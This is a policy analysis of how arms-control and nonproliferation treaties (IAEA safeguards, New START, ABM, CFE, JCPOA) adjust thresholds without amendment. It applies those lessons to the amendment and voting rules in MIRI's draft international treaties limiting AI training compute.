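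The protocol has two lists. Annex I covers activities such as making parts for uranium enrichment machines, and Annex II covers specialised equipment and materials. A government reports the scale of each Annex I activity every year and its exports of Annex II items every three months (Goodman and Stern, 2023). It reports imports if the IAEA asks. These are reporting lists, so a country can lawfully export an Annex II item as long as it reports the export to the IAEA.

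Article 16 of the protocol lets the Board change both lists on the advice of a working group of experts, which any member country can join. A change takes effect four months later in every country that has accepted the protocol. Countries do not ratify the change and have no right to object, and the IAEA's General Conference, where all members sit, does not vote on it. According to Mayhew (2023), in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, some governments had wanted the Conference to confirm each change, but others thought this would cause needless delay.

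On paper, this is much quicker than the chemical procedure, but the Board had never used it when Mayhew wrote, and the lists had become outdated. The entry on coolant pumps for reactors, for example, cites an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so a government could read it as excluding pumps built to the newer version. The list exempts reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. It also includes nuclear-grade graphite, which has become so much easier to get that reports on it may no longer be useful. A study by Mayhew's institute in Vienna looked at 38 technologies and described 12 that experts might consider adding or updating.

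Nobody is required to start a review, which is probably the main reason for the delay. The Board must first set up the working group, and its members have other priorities. Mayhew also warns that the power could go unused for so long that using it at all would look political. An earlier committee on strengthening safeguards, which met from 2005 to 2007, failed partly because governments treated it as a political exercise from the start. The European Commission also has no deadline for reviewing its 10^25 threshold. Regular reviews, even ones that changed nothing, would make a later change look routine.

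Annex II copies a list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, maintained to control its own trade. In 1993, when the IAEA was planning an earlier voluntary reporting scheme, its secretariat recommended using the suppliers' list along with any later amendments. The protocol's negotiators instead copied the list as it stood in 1996. An automatic link would have kept the annex current, but it would also have let the exporters decide what other countries had to report. A compute treaty that tied its threshold to the rules of the few countries with frontier developers would face the same objection.

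### Quantities that guide inspections

Safeguards agreements commit the IAEA to detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, but they don't say how much that is. The agency's secretariat uses these values:

- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, where it makes up at least 20 percent of the uranium;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

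The agency uses the significant quantity to help decide how often and how thoroughly to inspect. If a plant's operators could secretly remove 2 kg of plutonium a month, inspectors would have to come at least every four months to catch them before they had a significant quantity, which is 8 kg. The significant quantity is not a reporting threshold or a limit, since a government must declare plutonium in amounts far below 8 kg and may lawfully hold tonnes of it for peaceful purposes.

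Critics have said for decades that the values are too high. In 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of NRDC, an American environmental group, argued that a country could build a bomb with far less. A later paper published by NPEC, a think tank on nuclear proliferation, repeats their proposal to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to about 1 kg and 3 kg. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about who might build the bomb.

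The agency's definition of a significant quantity partly justifies its plutonium value. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", and it allows for material lost in processing. If a bomb needs 6 kg and its makers lose a quarter of their plutonium in processing, they have to divert 8 kg. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the value as the smallest amount that can explode, but it doesn't answer critics who think a competent designer needs much less than 6 kg. The agency may have accepted these critics' technical point, because according to a Wall Street Journal headline from August 1994, the IAEA said its plutonium threshold was too high.

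The stronger reason for keeping the values is that lower ones would make inspections more expensive. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. In the example above, inspectors would have to come every two months, or every two weeks at 1 kg. Slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), which call the current values overly generous, put the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards at about 20 tonnes in 1984 and 420 tonnes in 2019. Over the same period, the agency's verification budget grew only from about $70 million to $160 million. The secretariat could lower the values without changing a treaty, but the governments that approve its budget would have to pay for the extra inspections.

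Lowering the significant quantity might not help much at large plants. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can account for it to within 1 percent. The error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the agency cut the significant quantity from 8 kg to 1 kg, its target would be more realistic, but its instruments still could not detect a loss that small.

The IAEA can also change how much it inspects without changing the values. Nuclear Policy 101 says that in a country with an Additional Protocol, inspectors may visit an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times, because the agency has more information about the rest of the country's nuclear industry. A compute regulator could similarly make fewer site visits to developers that disclose how they use all their chips.

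Compute inspectors would need working values of their own. In the earlier example, an inspector repeated 60 of a training run's 1,000 logged intervals to catch a log that was 5 percent false. If experts decided that falsifying 2.5 percent was enough to hide something dangerous, the inspector would have to repeat about 110 intervals for the same chance of catching it. The inspectorate should be free to make that change on its own, since it alters neither what developers report nor how much compute they may use. But somebody has to pay for the extra computing, and the nuclear example suggests that an old value can stay in use for decades if nobody does.

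### Changes that each country had to accept

Each safeguards agreement comes with a set of technical arrangements between the IAEA and the country. One of them, Code 3.1, says when the government must send the design of a new nuclear plant. The 1976 version required this at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A plant can take years to build, so inspectors might not learn about it until it was almost finished. In 1992 the IAEA's Board called on governments to send the information as soon as they decided to build.

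Mayhew lists early design information among the measures the IAEA could introduce under its existing authority. The agency did not need a new treaty, but each country had to accept the new version of Code 3.1, which requires this information. Iran was the last country with significant nuclear activities to accept it, in February 2003. In March 2007, after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran said it was going back to the 1976 version. The IAEA replied that neither side could change or suspend the arrangement alone.

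The difference mattered in September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA that it was building an enrichment plant at Fordow. Under the 1992 version, Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. Iran argued that the 1976 version applied and that it was reporting early, because no nuclear material had arrived. Iran applied the 1992 version again under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021. The IAEA still considers Iran bound by that version.

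The IAEA had a similar problem with small-quantities protocols, which exempt countries with very little nuclear material from most safeguards procedures. Under the original text, such a country didn't have to send a first report on its material, and the IAEA couldn't carry out routine inspections to check that it had as little as it claimed. In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness and approved a new text that requires the first report, allows inspections and excludes any country that has or plans a nuclear facility.

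The IAEA's Board could stop offering the old text immediately, but it couldn't rewrite the protocols that countries already had, so the agency had to exchange letters with each government. Most accepted the new text, but about twenty still hadn't by 2024. Many of these are small countries with no nuclear industry, where the delay probably matters little. The delay was more serious in Saudi Arabia, which kept the old text for years while building a small research reactor and asked to end the arrangement only in 2024.

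Asking each country separately therefore worked for most members, but it gave the agency little power over a government that had something to hide. A compute treaty could have the same weakness if it left notice periods to be agreed with each country separately. Suppose every government agreed to give two weeks' notice of a large training run, and the inspectors later wanted two months. Governments with no large runs would have no reason to refuse the change, but a government planning a secret run would.

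### What each power changed

| Power | Who must agree | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the chemical schedules | All members, by silence, or by consensus or a two-thirds vote after an objection | Four new entries on the list, with new duties to declare and accept inspections |
| Changing the Additional Protocol's annexes | The IAEA's Board, on expert advice | None by 2023 |
| Resetting significant quantities | The IAEA's secretariat, with governments paying for the result | None since 1980, so no extra inspections |
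| Changing Code 3.1 and small-quantities protocols | The IAEA and each country | Stricter obligations for most countries, with a dispute over Iran's |

Of the three procedures that can bind a country without its individual consent, the chemical one is the slowest, but it is the only one that has produced a change. It probably helped that any member could start it and that each official body then had a deadline. But the Novichok proposal also followed a notorious crime, and no comparable event pushed the IAEA's Board to update its list of coolant pumps. A compute threshold will usually become outdated without such an event, as that list did, so a compute treaty would need both a right for any member to propose a change and a fixed date by which somebody has to consider one.

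## What could arms-control commissions change without an amendment?

In the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, a joint commission could change inspection procedures, equipment lists and reporting dates without approval from either country's legislature. Changing a limit on weapons required an amendment and ratification. New START, which capped each country's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, followed this division until it expired in February 2026. The division was harder to maintain in other agreements, because the parties changed how much a limit allowed by revising a definition, a map or a counting rule without changing the number itself.

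### Limits in the treaty, detail in the protocol

The two governments usually wrote an arms treaty in layers. A short main text contained the central limits, a protocol set out the procedures for inspections and notices, and annexes added technical detail, such as the equipment inspectors could carry. All the layers were legally binding, and the legislatures approved them together. But a standing treaty commission, with delegates from each party, could later change parts of the protocol and annexes.

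The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, better known as New START, dates from April 2010. Article II gave each country seven years from the treaty's entry into force to get down to three limits:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

The treaty also set the rules for counting warheads. A commission that could change those rules could in effect have changed the limit. Each warhead on a deployed missile counted as one, but so did each deployed bomber, however many weapons it could carry. A country with 60 bombers therefore used 60 of the 1,550 warheads it was allowed. If each bomber had counted as ten, the same aircraft would have used 600, and a country at the limit would have had to take 540 warheads off its missiles.

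Article XV provided two ways to change the text. Under its first paragraph, an amendment entered into force by the same procedure as the treaty, which in the United States required going back to the Senate. Under its second paragraph, the parties were to use the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met at least twice a year in Geneva, to agree on changes to the protocol that "do not affect substantive rights or obligations".

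The treaty didn't define "substantive". The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet issued while the Senate was considering the treaty, described technical changes by commissions as a well-established practice. It gave examples from the 1991 START treaty, whose commission had agreed on extra checks of the size of submarine missiles, notices about rescheduled activities, and a rule about diplomats meeting inspectors on arrival.

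New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission did similar work. Its delegates signed eight agreements by the end of 2017. The first, *Agreement Number 1* (2012), was about demonstrations of recording equipment. A 2014 agreement dealt with the covers that hid the details of American warheads while Russian inspectors counted them. The Americans had to measure the cover's position twice, and the average had to be within three centimetres of an agreed value.

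Three of the eight agreements relied expressly on the power to change the protocol, and their changes took effect on signature. In 2015 the delegates replaced a sentence to give themselves more time for a yearly discussion. In April 2017 they rewrote two items in a list of American radiation detectors. That October they changed the dates for exchanging data in 2018, so that the figures would run up to 5 February, when the limits began to apply, instead of the end of the month. Each government therefore received the other's totals for the day it first had to comply.

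A compute treaty could give a commission the same sort of work, such as replacing an outdated model of power meter or moving a reporting date. These changes are routine, but if each one needed ratification, inspectors would be stuck with old equipment.

New START's commission could also consider whether a new kind of weapon fell under the treaty. *New START ABA*, the State Department's article-by-article analysis, explains that a country deploying a disputed weapon had to try to resolve the question in the commission but did not have to delay deployment. Under a compute treaty with the same rule, a government could complete several training runs on an unfamiliar type of chip while the commission was still discussing how to count its operations. The drafters could prevent this by requiring the government to count the chip at its full advertised speed until the commission decided otherwise.

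### A number the commission chose every year

Each year the two countries also used the New START commission to set how much missile-test data they would exchange. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements of its performance, called telemetry. Under the protocol, the countries were to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five each per year. They agreed on the number after discussing it in the commission, and each country then picked which of its own launches to share data from.

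This is close to an adjustable compute threshold, because the legislatures had approved a range in advance and a standing body could choose any number within it. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's yearly *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* set the number at one launch per party for every year from 2012 to 2019.

The commission's discussions were confidential, so we can't tell from its published decisions whether either government asked for more. But the procedure favoured a low number, because the exchange had to be equal and either government could refuse a higher one. The Montreal Protocol's parties could threaten to outvote a reluctant government, which isn't possible in a treaty between two countries.

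The yearly choice also had no default. In 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the State Department said that Russia had refused to meet in the commission. Inside Defense reports that the United States then declined to provide telemetry on its own, because the treaty called for exchanges only on an agreed number of launches. Since the commission did not meet to agree on a number, neither side had a duty to share telemetry. A compute treaty could avoid this by keeping last year's number in force until the commission agreed on another.

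New START's numbers came under different rules depending on where the negotiators had put them:

| Number | Where it was | How the parties could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 warheads | Treaty | Amendment and ratification |
| Up to five launches a year for telemetry | Protocol | Open to argument, because a higher ceiling would not by itself have forced anyone to share more |
| One launch a year | Yearly decision | New decision |
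| 65 days to hold the yearly telemetry discussion | Protocol | Commission agreement, which made it 120 days in 2015 |
| Three centimetres for the position of a warhead cover | Commission agreement | New commission agreement |
| Ten years in force | Treaty | One extension of up to five years, by agreement between the governments |

Extending the treaty's cap on warheads was by far the most important change the governments made without ratification, and mattered much more than revising a list of detectors. *New START ABA* had told the Senate in 2010 that an extension would not need its consent, and the Senate approved that option along with the rest of the treaty. In early 2021, two weeks after taking office, President Biden agreed with President Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years. The drafters of a compute treaty could likewise write in a lower cap that the governments may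 adopt later by agreement.

### What ended in February 2026

Much of New START had stopped working before it expired. The United States and Russia had carried out 18 inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, The Republic reports. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said Russia couldn't allow American inspections while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. The Kremlin still promised to respect the treaty's caps, but Russia stopped sending data, notices and telemetry. The United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

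The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. RFE/RL reported that this left the two countries, which have about 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, with no binding limits on their arsenals. The expiry ended the legal duty to stay below 1,550 deployed warheads and the legal basis for restarting inspections. The commission and its standing agreements also ended, because they lasted only as long as the treaty.

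Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, calls the commission an "all-important mechanism". It helped keep inspections practical, but it could do nothing once one government stopped attending, and it had no power to extend the treaty a second time. A compute agreement with a fixed term would have the same weakness. If its cap is meant to outlast the first extension, the drafters should let the parties renew the agreement more than once.

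### Which interceptors did the ABM Treaty limit?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that a country with strong defences might feel safe enough to strike first, so its rival would build more missiles to get through them. Each country could defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut the ABM Treaty's allowance to one missile-defense site each. Both governments wanted the change, and it made the treaty stricter, but because it altered a central limit, they ratified the protocol. It entered into force in 1976.

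The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission could adopt and amend regulations on procedures, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, and it considered proposals to amend the treaty. It also reached understandings about what the treaty meant. The treaty forbade testing ordinary air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", and in 1978 the delegates agreed on what that phrase covered. In 1985 they added an understanding about using air-defence equipment at test ranges. Neither understanding went to the Senate.

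This way of working became controversial in the 1990s, when the United States was developing interceptors against shorter-range missiles like the Scuds Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty didn't limit those interceptors, but a good enough one might also stop a long-range missile. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the treaty had no precise line between the permitted interceptors and the limited ones. The United States therefore opened talks in the commission on where to draw it.

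After nearly four years of talks, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a set of agreements in New York on 26 September 1997. The Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems* describes the ceremony. The line between legal and illegal interceptors depended mainly on speed. An interceptor that flew at 3 kilometres a second or less was legal if nobody tested it against a target with a speed above 5 kilometres a second or a range above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors had to meet the same testing rule, but meeting it did not guarantee that they were legal.

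The dividing line between the two kinds of defence could be seen as an explanation of the treaty or as an amendment. The argument for an explanation was that the 1972 text already treated the two kinds differently, and the commission was only defining where one ended and the other began. Critics in Congress thought the line would place new restrictions on defences that the treaty had left free. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the agreements, accused President Clinton of planning to use an "agreed statement" in the commission to avoid the Senate. A 1994 law already required the president to submit any agreement that substantively modified the treaty, and Clinton promised to send the dividing line to the Senate.

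He resisted longer over a related memorandum that named four countries as successors to the Soviet Union. His administration argued that recognising a successor is a routine part of carrying out an existing treaty. Opponents replied that the memorandum would expand a two-country treaty to five. The United States could then no longer amend it with Russia alone, and three more governments would get a vote in the commission.

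The Senate settled the matter in May 1997 by making its approval of a different treaty, a European arms agreement that Clinton needed, conditional on his submitting the memorandum. Clinton agreed in a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduces, but insisted that the memorandum made "no substantive change" and that he was not conceding the legal point.

Russia approved the 1997 agreements in 2000, according to the Arms Control Association, but the U.S. Senate never did. START II, a 1993 treaty, would have cut each country's deployed warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* recounts that the Russian parliament had made the treaty's entry into force depend on American ratification of the 1997 agreements. This made the line between two types of interceptor an obstacle to removing thousands of warheads. START II never took effect, and the United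 States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

A compute treaty would have a similar gap if it limited training but not the running of finished models. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task look like ordinary use, but their purpose is training. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 6 × 10^25 on such attempts. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would break a limit of 10^26, but a commission could later bring the same run well within the limit by deciding that the attempts don't count. Negotiators should settle in the treaty's text whether they count before any state ratifies it.

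### Tank allowances and the flank map

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, let countries change some of their own limits by sending a notice. It allowed two groups of members, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The members of each group divided that total among themselves.

A country could later raise its share if others in its group gave up as much. If one ally lowered its allowance from 4,000 tanks to 3,700, another could go from 2,000 to 2,300. The countries making the change had to notify the other parties at least 90 days in advance, but nobody had to ratify it. These trades didn't affect the treaty's main purpose, which was to stop either group from massing enough weapons for a surprise attack. A separate rule limited each country to 13,300 tanks, so a group couldn't concentrate its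 whole allowance in one army.

Allies could trade chip allowances under a compute treaty in the same way. If a group of countries had a combined ceiling of 10^21 FLOP/s, one member could give up 10^20 and another could add it. The treaty would also need a maximum for each country, because a group that pooled all its chips in one place could do much larger training runs than its members could separately.

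The CFE treaty had tighter rules for the northern and southern edges of the area it covered, known as the flanks. Norway and Turkey, for instance, didn't want the Soviet Union to move forces from central Europe to their borders. After the Soviet Union broke up, these rules restricted Russia on its own territory, including around Chechnya, where it went to war in 1994. When the flank limits took full effect in November 1995, Russia exceeded them.

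In May 1996 the parties agreed to a new map that kept Russia's original limits but applied them to a smaller zone. The Arms Control Association's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* lists those limits as 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured combat vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces. If Russia had 1,250 tanks in the smaller zone and 400 in the regions that were removed, for example, it would have been 350 over the limit on the old map and 50 below it on the new one.

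The parties had clearly loosened the limit, but Russia accepted new obligations in return. Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in April 1997 that the regions outside the new zone would face new constraints and extra verification. From May 1999, four of those regions would have their own limits on armoured vehicles.

American officials disagreed about who had to approve the new map. Joe Biden confirmed in the Senate's debate that the Clinton administration had first wanted simple-majority votes in both houses of Congress. Clinton then sent the agreement to the Senate as a treaty change, but his message, which the U.S. Senate printed, called this "a matter of accommodation", so that he could get the Senate's consent without admitting that he needed it.

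The Senate approved the agreement unanimously on 14 May 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton to Submit ABM Amendments' to the Senate*. The parties had been applying parts of it provisionally, but that arrangement was due to end the next day. Provisional application lets a new rule work while legislatures consider it. It also puts pressure on them, because rejecting the rule means undoing something that governments already rely on.

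The Senate also required, as one of its conditions, that any later change to the flank map come back to it unless the change was "solely of a minor administrative or technical nature" (White House, 1997). That exception would presumably have covered moving a boundary by a few hundred metres to correct a surveying error, but not removing another Russian region.

Russia's neighbours were also worried because the agreement recognised Russia's right to use the treaty's existing "flexibilities", which included taking over allowances that other countries gave up. Undersecretary of State Lynn Davis stressed that this did not entitle Russia to station forces in those countries. But a small country with Russian troops already on its soil might find it hard to refuse a request for its tank allowance. Transfers by notice are therefore safest between countries that are able to refuse each other's requests.

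### What counted towards Iran's 300 kilograms

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political agreement, and the US Senate never voted on it as a treaty. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Iran agreed that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

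A Joint Commission of the participants supervised the deal. In a decision about fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, the Joint Commission (2015) cited its role in "providing guidance on implementation matters" as its authority and described the result as a common understanding of what the deal covered. Like the ABM Treaty's commission, it claimed to be interpreting the commitments.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (September 2016) disclosed that the commission had secretly exempted some low-enriched uranium in solid waste, liquid waste and sludge from the 300 kg limit. The institute, an American think tank headed by the former weapons inspector David Albright, didn't know how much uranium was involved. But an official had told it that Iran would otherwise have been over the limit in January 2016, on the day sanctions relief was due to begin.

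The White House rejected the report. According to the Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions*, Albright replied that the exemptions were permanent, so they could not be a way to give Iran a little more time.

Supporters of the decision had a good technical argument. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) reports that Iran had accumulated more than 100 kg of waste containing low-enriched uranium, and the commission judged that uranium "unrecoverable". If Iran had 290 kg of usable uranium and another 20 kg mixed into sludge, the sludge would put it over a limit on all enriched uranium without bringing it any closer to a bomb.

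That argument depends on the uranium staying unrecoverable. When the Joint Commission (2017) made a similar decision about uranium stuck in the equipment of a powder plant, it excluded the material from the limit on the condition that, for 15 years from January 2016, Iran didn't build or operate a facility that could recover it. With that condition, the decision changed what the limit covered but did little to weaken its purpose.

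The commission's secrecy is harder to defend. The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* argued that the commission could grant more exemptions, including ones that mattered for building a bomb, without the public knowing. People outside the deal who heard that Iran was below 300 kg couldn't have known that the total excluded some of its uranium.

On 23 December 2016 the commission let the IAEA publish eight documents totalling 45 pages. The IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l'Agence* (2017) reproduces them. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV (2016), quoted the wording on waste to show that the material was legitimately outside the limit. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, however, judged that four of the documents approved concessions that went beyond the deal, on subjects such as heavy water and the shielded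 chambers for handling radioactive material.

Publication therefore didn't end the argument, but it let critics address the actual decisions and separate the waste, where the technical case was strong, from larger concessions. If the commission had published the documents when it adopted them, it could have made that case before anyone accused it of hiding a loophole.

A limit on chips would raise the same kind of question. Suppose a country is allowed up to one million H100s and has 1,020,000, of which 30,000 are broken. A commission could reasonably leave the broken ones out of the count, as long as inspectors seal them and nobody repairs them. It should also publish how many it left out.

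### Telling detail from substance

None of these commissions changed a central number on its own authority, but the changes that left those numbers alone varied widely in importance. The 2015 agreement on telemetry rewrote a sentence of New START's protocol and affected almost nothing beyond the delegates' schedules. The flank agreement kept all three Russian limits but allowed hundreds more weapons in places where they had been illegal.

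A better test is whether the change would let a party lawfully do something it couldn't do before. A compute commission could apply this test using reported data. Before it changed a counting rule, its staff could recalculate the previous year's declared runs under the old and new rules. If no total moved by more than the inspectors' measurement error, the change would probably be technical. If the new rule reduced a run's total from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to 9 × 10^25, below a limit of 10^26, the change would be substantive, even if the commission called it a clarification.

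The recalculation would miss changes in behaviour, because developers would move work into whatever category the new rule exempted. To help detect this, the commission could adopt the rule for a one-year trial, compare the next set of reports with the recalculated ones, and drop the rule if exempt work had grown suspiciously fast.

Loosening a limit needs particular care because a government may ask for it when it has already exceeded the limit or is about to. Russia was already above its flank limits when the parties redrew the map, and Iran would reportedly have exceeded its limit without the exemptions. In both cases, the other parties chose to change what the limit covered rather than declare a violation and risk losing the agreement. That can be sensible, especially if the old rule was badly drawn, but the government asking for the change benefits from a looser limit. Requiring both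 parties' consent protects each from having a stricter limit imposed on it, but it doesn't protect anyone else if the two agree to relax the limits together.

One option is to let a commission tighten the rules by technical decision but require publication and a legislature's approval to loosen them. This works for a simple cap, but some changes loosen the rules for one country and tighten them for another. If a commission decided to count 8-bit operations at half weight, a country that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could use twice as many operations under the same limit, while a country that trained in 16-bit arithmetic would gain nothing. The commission would have to treat the change as a loosening for the first country, and the second might reasonably want something in return.

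## How would proposed AI treaties change their own thresholds?

Two draft agreements from the research group MIRI would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow changes to that number without a new treaty. One would let a majority of a 15-country council change it, while the other would give the United States and China each a veto over changes. The two governments opened talks on AI in September 2026, but so far they have announced an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents, not a limit on compute.

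### Two drafts with the same numbers

The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every cognitive task, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) reworks the draft around a coalition led by the United States and China. Below, "book treaty" refers to the earlier draft and "coalition agreement" to the later one.

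Both texts use the same numbers:

- nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP;
- nobody may carry out a post-training run above 10^23 FLOP;
- governments must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they start;
- runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report.

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, the largest legal run would cost about $700,000. DeepSeek-V3, close to the state of the art in 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models exceed 10^24. They set the threshold below the current frontier to leave room for better algorithms.

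Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. A company could therefore use at most 10^23 FLOP in one run to further train the largest Llama 3 model, about 0.3 percent of the compute Meta had already used to train it. Neither draft says whether several consecutive runs count as one.

Both drafts in effect require permission, not just notice, for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Under the book treaty, the developer's government must hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. If the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. The coalition agreement requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, although one of its notes conflicts with that article by saying that these runs need a report "but not approval".

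### Changing the ban by majority vote

The book treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, an Executive Council of 15 countries and a technical secretariat under a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the council, but no veto.

Article IV of the draft allows the secretariat to modify the training limits through the process in Article III. The Director-General proposes a new number, and the council tries to reach consensus. If it has not done so within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. The quorum is ten members, so if only ten attend and all vote, six governments can change the limit for everyone, even if the United States and China both object. The draft does not require separate majorities, like those in the Montreal Protocol, to protect the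 countries that own most of the chips.

The Director-General can change the limit alone and immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The security-risk condition suggests that these emergency changes should only tighten the rules, but the draft doesn't require that. It also doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change once it lapses.

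Lowering a threshold overnight could have severe consequences for runs already under way. Under the book treaty, members must assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without explicit authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and they may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Suppose a developer is halfway through a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the Director-General lowers the ban threshold to 10^23 FLOP. Its government has to halt the run. If the agency had approved the run only by letting 30 days pass, the developer might lack the explicit authorisation that protects it from that assumption. A transitional rule for such runs would remove this danger.

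The voting rules also make it easier to raise the limit for everyone than to exempt one project. The council needs a two-thirds majority to let a single medical or self-driving project exceed 10^24 FLOP, but an ordinary majority could raise the general limit to 10^25. The drafters probably didn't intend this. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any increase would fix it.

Who can change the limits may also depend on where the treaty puts them. The drafters say that a real treaty might well leave such details out of its main text. If negotiators moved the limits to an annex and dropped the secretariat's special power to change them, the conference would revise them on the council's recommendation. Each member has one vote in the conference, so a country with no data centres would have as much voting power as the United States.

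### Is lowering the ban to 10^23 a detail?

Article XIV of the book treaty lets the secretariat, with a majority of the council, change "specific definitions and implementation methods". Fundamental revisions to an article's purpose or to the voting procedures require an amendment.

The council could almost certainly lower the ban to 10^23 FLOP by an ordinary vote, although the same article, read alone, would seem to require an amendment. It defines amendments as revisions to the main body of the treaty, where the 10^24 limit appears. But Article IV specifically gives the secretariat power over the training limits, and lawyers normally let a specific rule prevail over a general one.

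There is a good argument that lowering the threshold would be only a technical update. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a ban at 10^23 FLOP in two years will cover about the same capabilities as a ban at 10^24 FLOP does today.

But the ban's threshold is tied to the limit on unmonitored chips. Both drafts let people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, without monitoring. At half of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about four years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so an illegal run on unmonitored chips is hardly practical. A run of 10^23 FLOP would take less than five months. To stretch that to four years, the agency would have to monitor anyone with two H100s. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford, while two cost about as much as an expensive car. Lowering the ban's threshold tenfold could therefore bring inspectors to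 many small companies and university departments that were previously exempt from monitoring.

The secretariat can also propose a smaller permitted cluster size, subject to the same majority vote. Both changes might legally count as details, but a government that ratified the treaty on the understanding that inspectors would visit only large data centres could fairly say that together they are more than details.

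Some changes to the limit would be hard to defend as changes of detail. If the council raised it to 10^26 FLOP, developers could resume the kind of training that the treaty was meant to stop. If the council cut it to 10^21, it would ban even small runs that now need no report, although the preamble promises to preserve access to the benefits of safe AI. The draft sets no number beyond which a change to the limit counts as a change to the treaty's purpose. A member that thought the council had gone too far would have to complain to the council itself.

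The council could also change what is legal by redefining a run, without changing the 10^24 or 10^23 figures. Suppose a developer does five post-training runs of 8 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model. Each is below the 10^23 limit, but together they total 4 × 10^23. If the council redefined a run to include everything a developer does to one model in a year, the developer would have to stop after the first. This would close an obvious loophole, but it would also cut the developer's yearly allowance by at least three-quarters.

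### Unanimity and silence

An amendment to the book treaty needs the support of a third of the members before the others have to consider it. All members must then accept it, "with no negative votes". Under the next paragraph, a proposal that the council recommends passes unless a member rejects it within 90 days.

The two rules are consistent if silence counts as acceptance once the council has recommended the amendment. Suppose the treaty has 100 members, and 60 accept an amendment while 40 never reply. If the council has recommended the amendment, it passes on day 90. Otherwise it fails, because 40 members haven't accepted it. A single rejection defeats it in either case.

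The wording of the book treaty's 90-day rule resembles that of the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which applies only to technical changes. If the book treaty's rule also covered technical changes, it would contradict Article III, because one government could block a new limit that the council had approved by majority. It makes more sense to read the rule as excluding technical changes, though a real treaty should say so.

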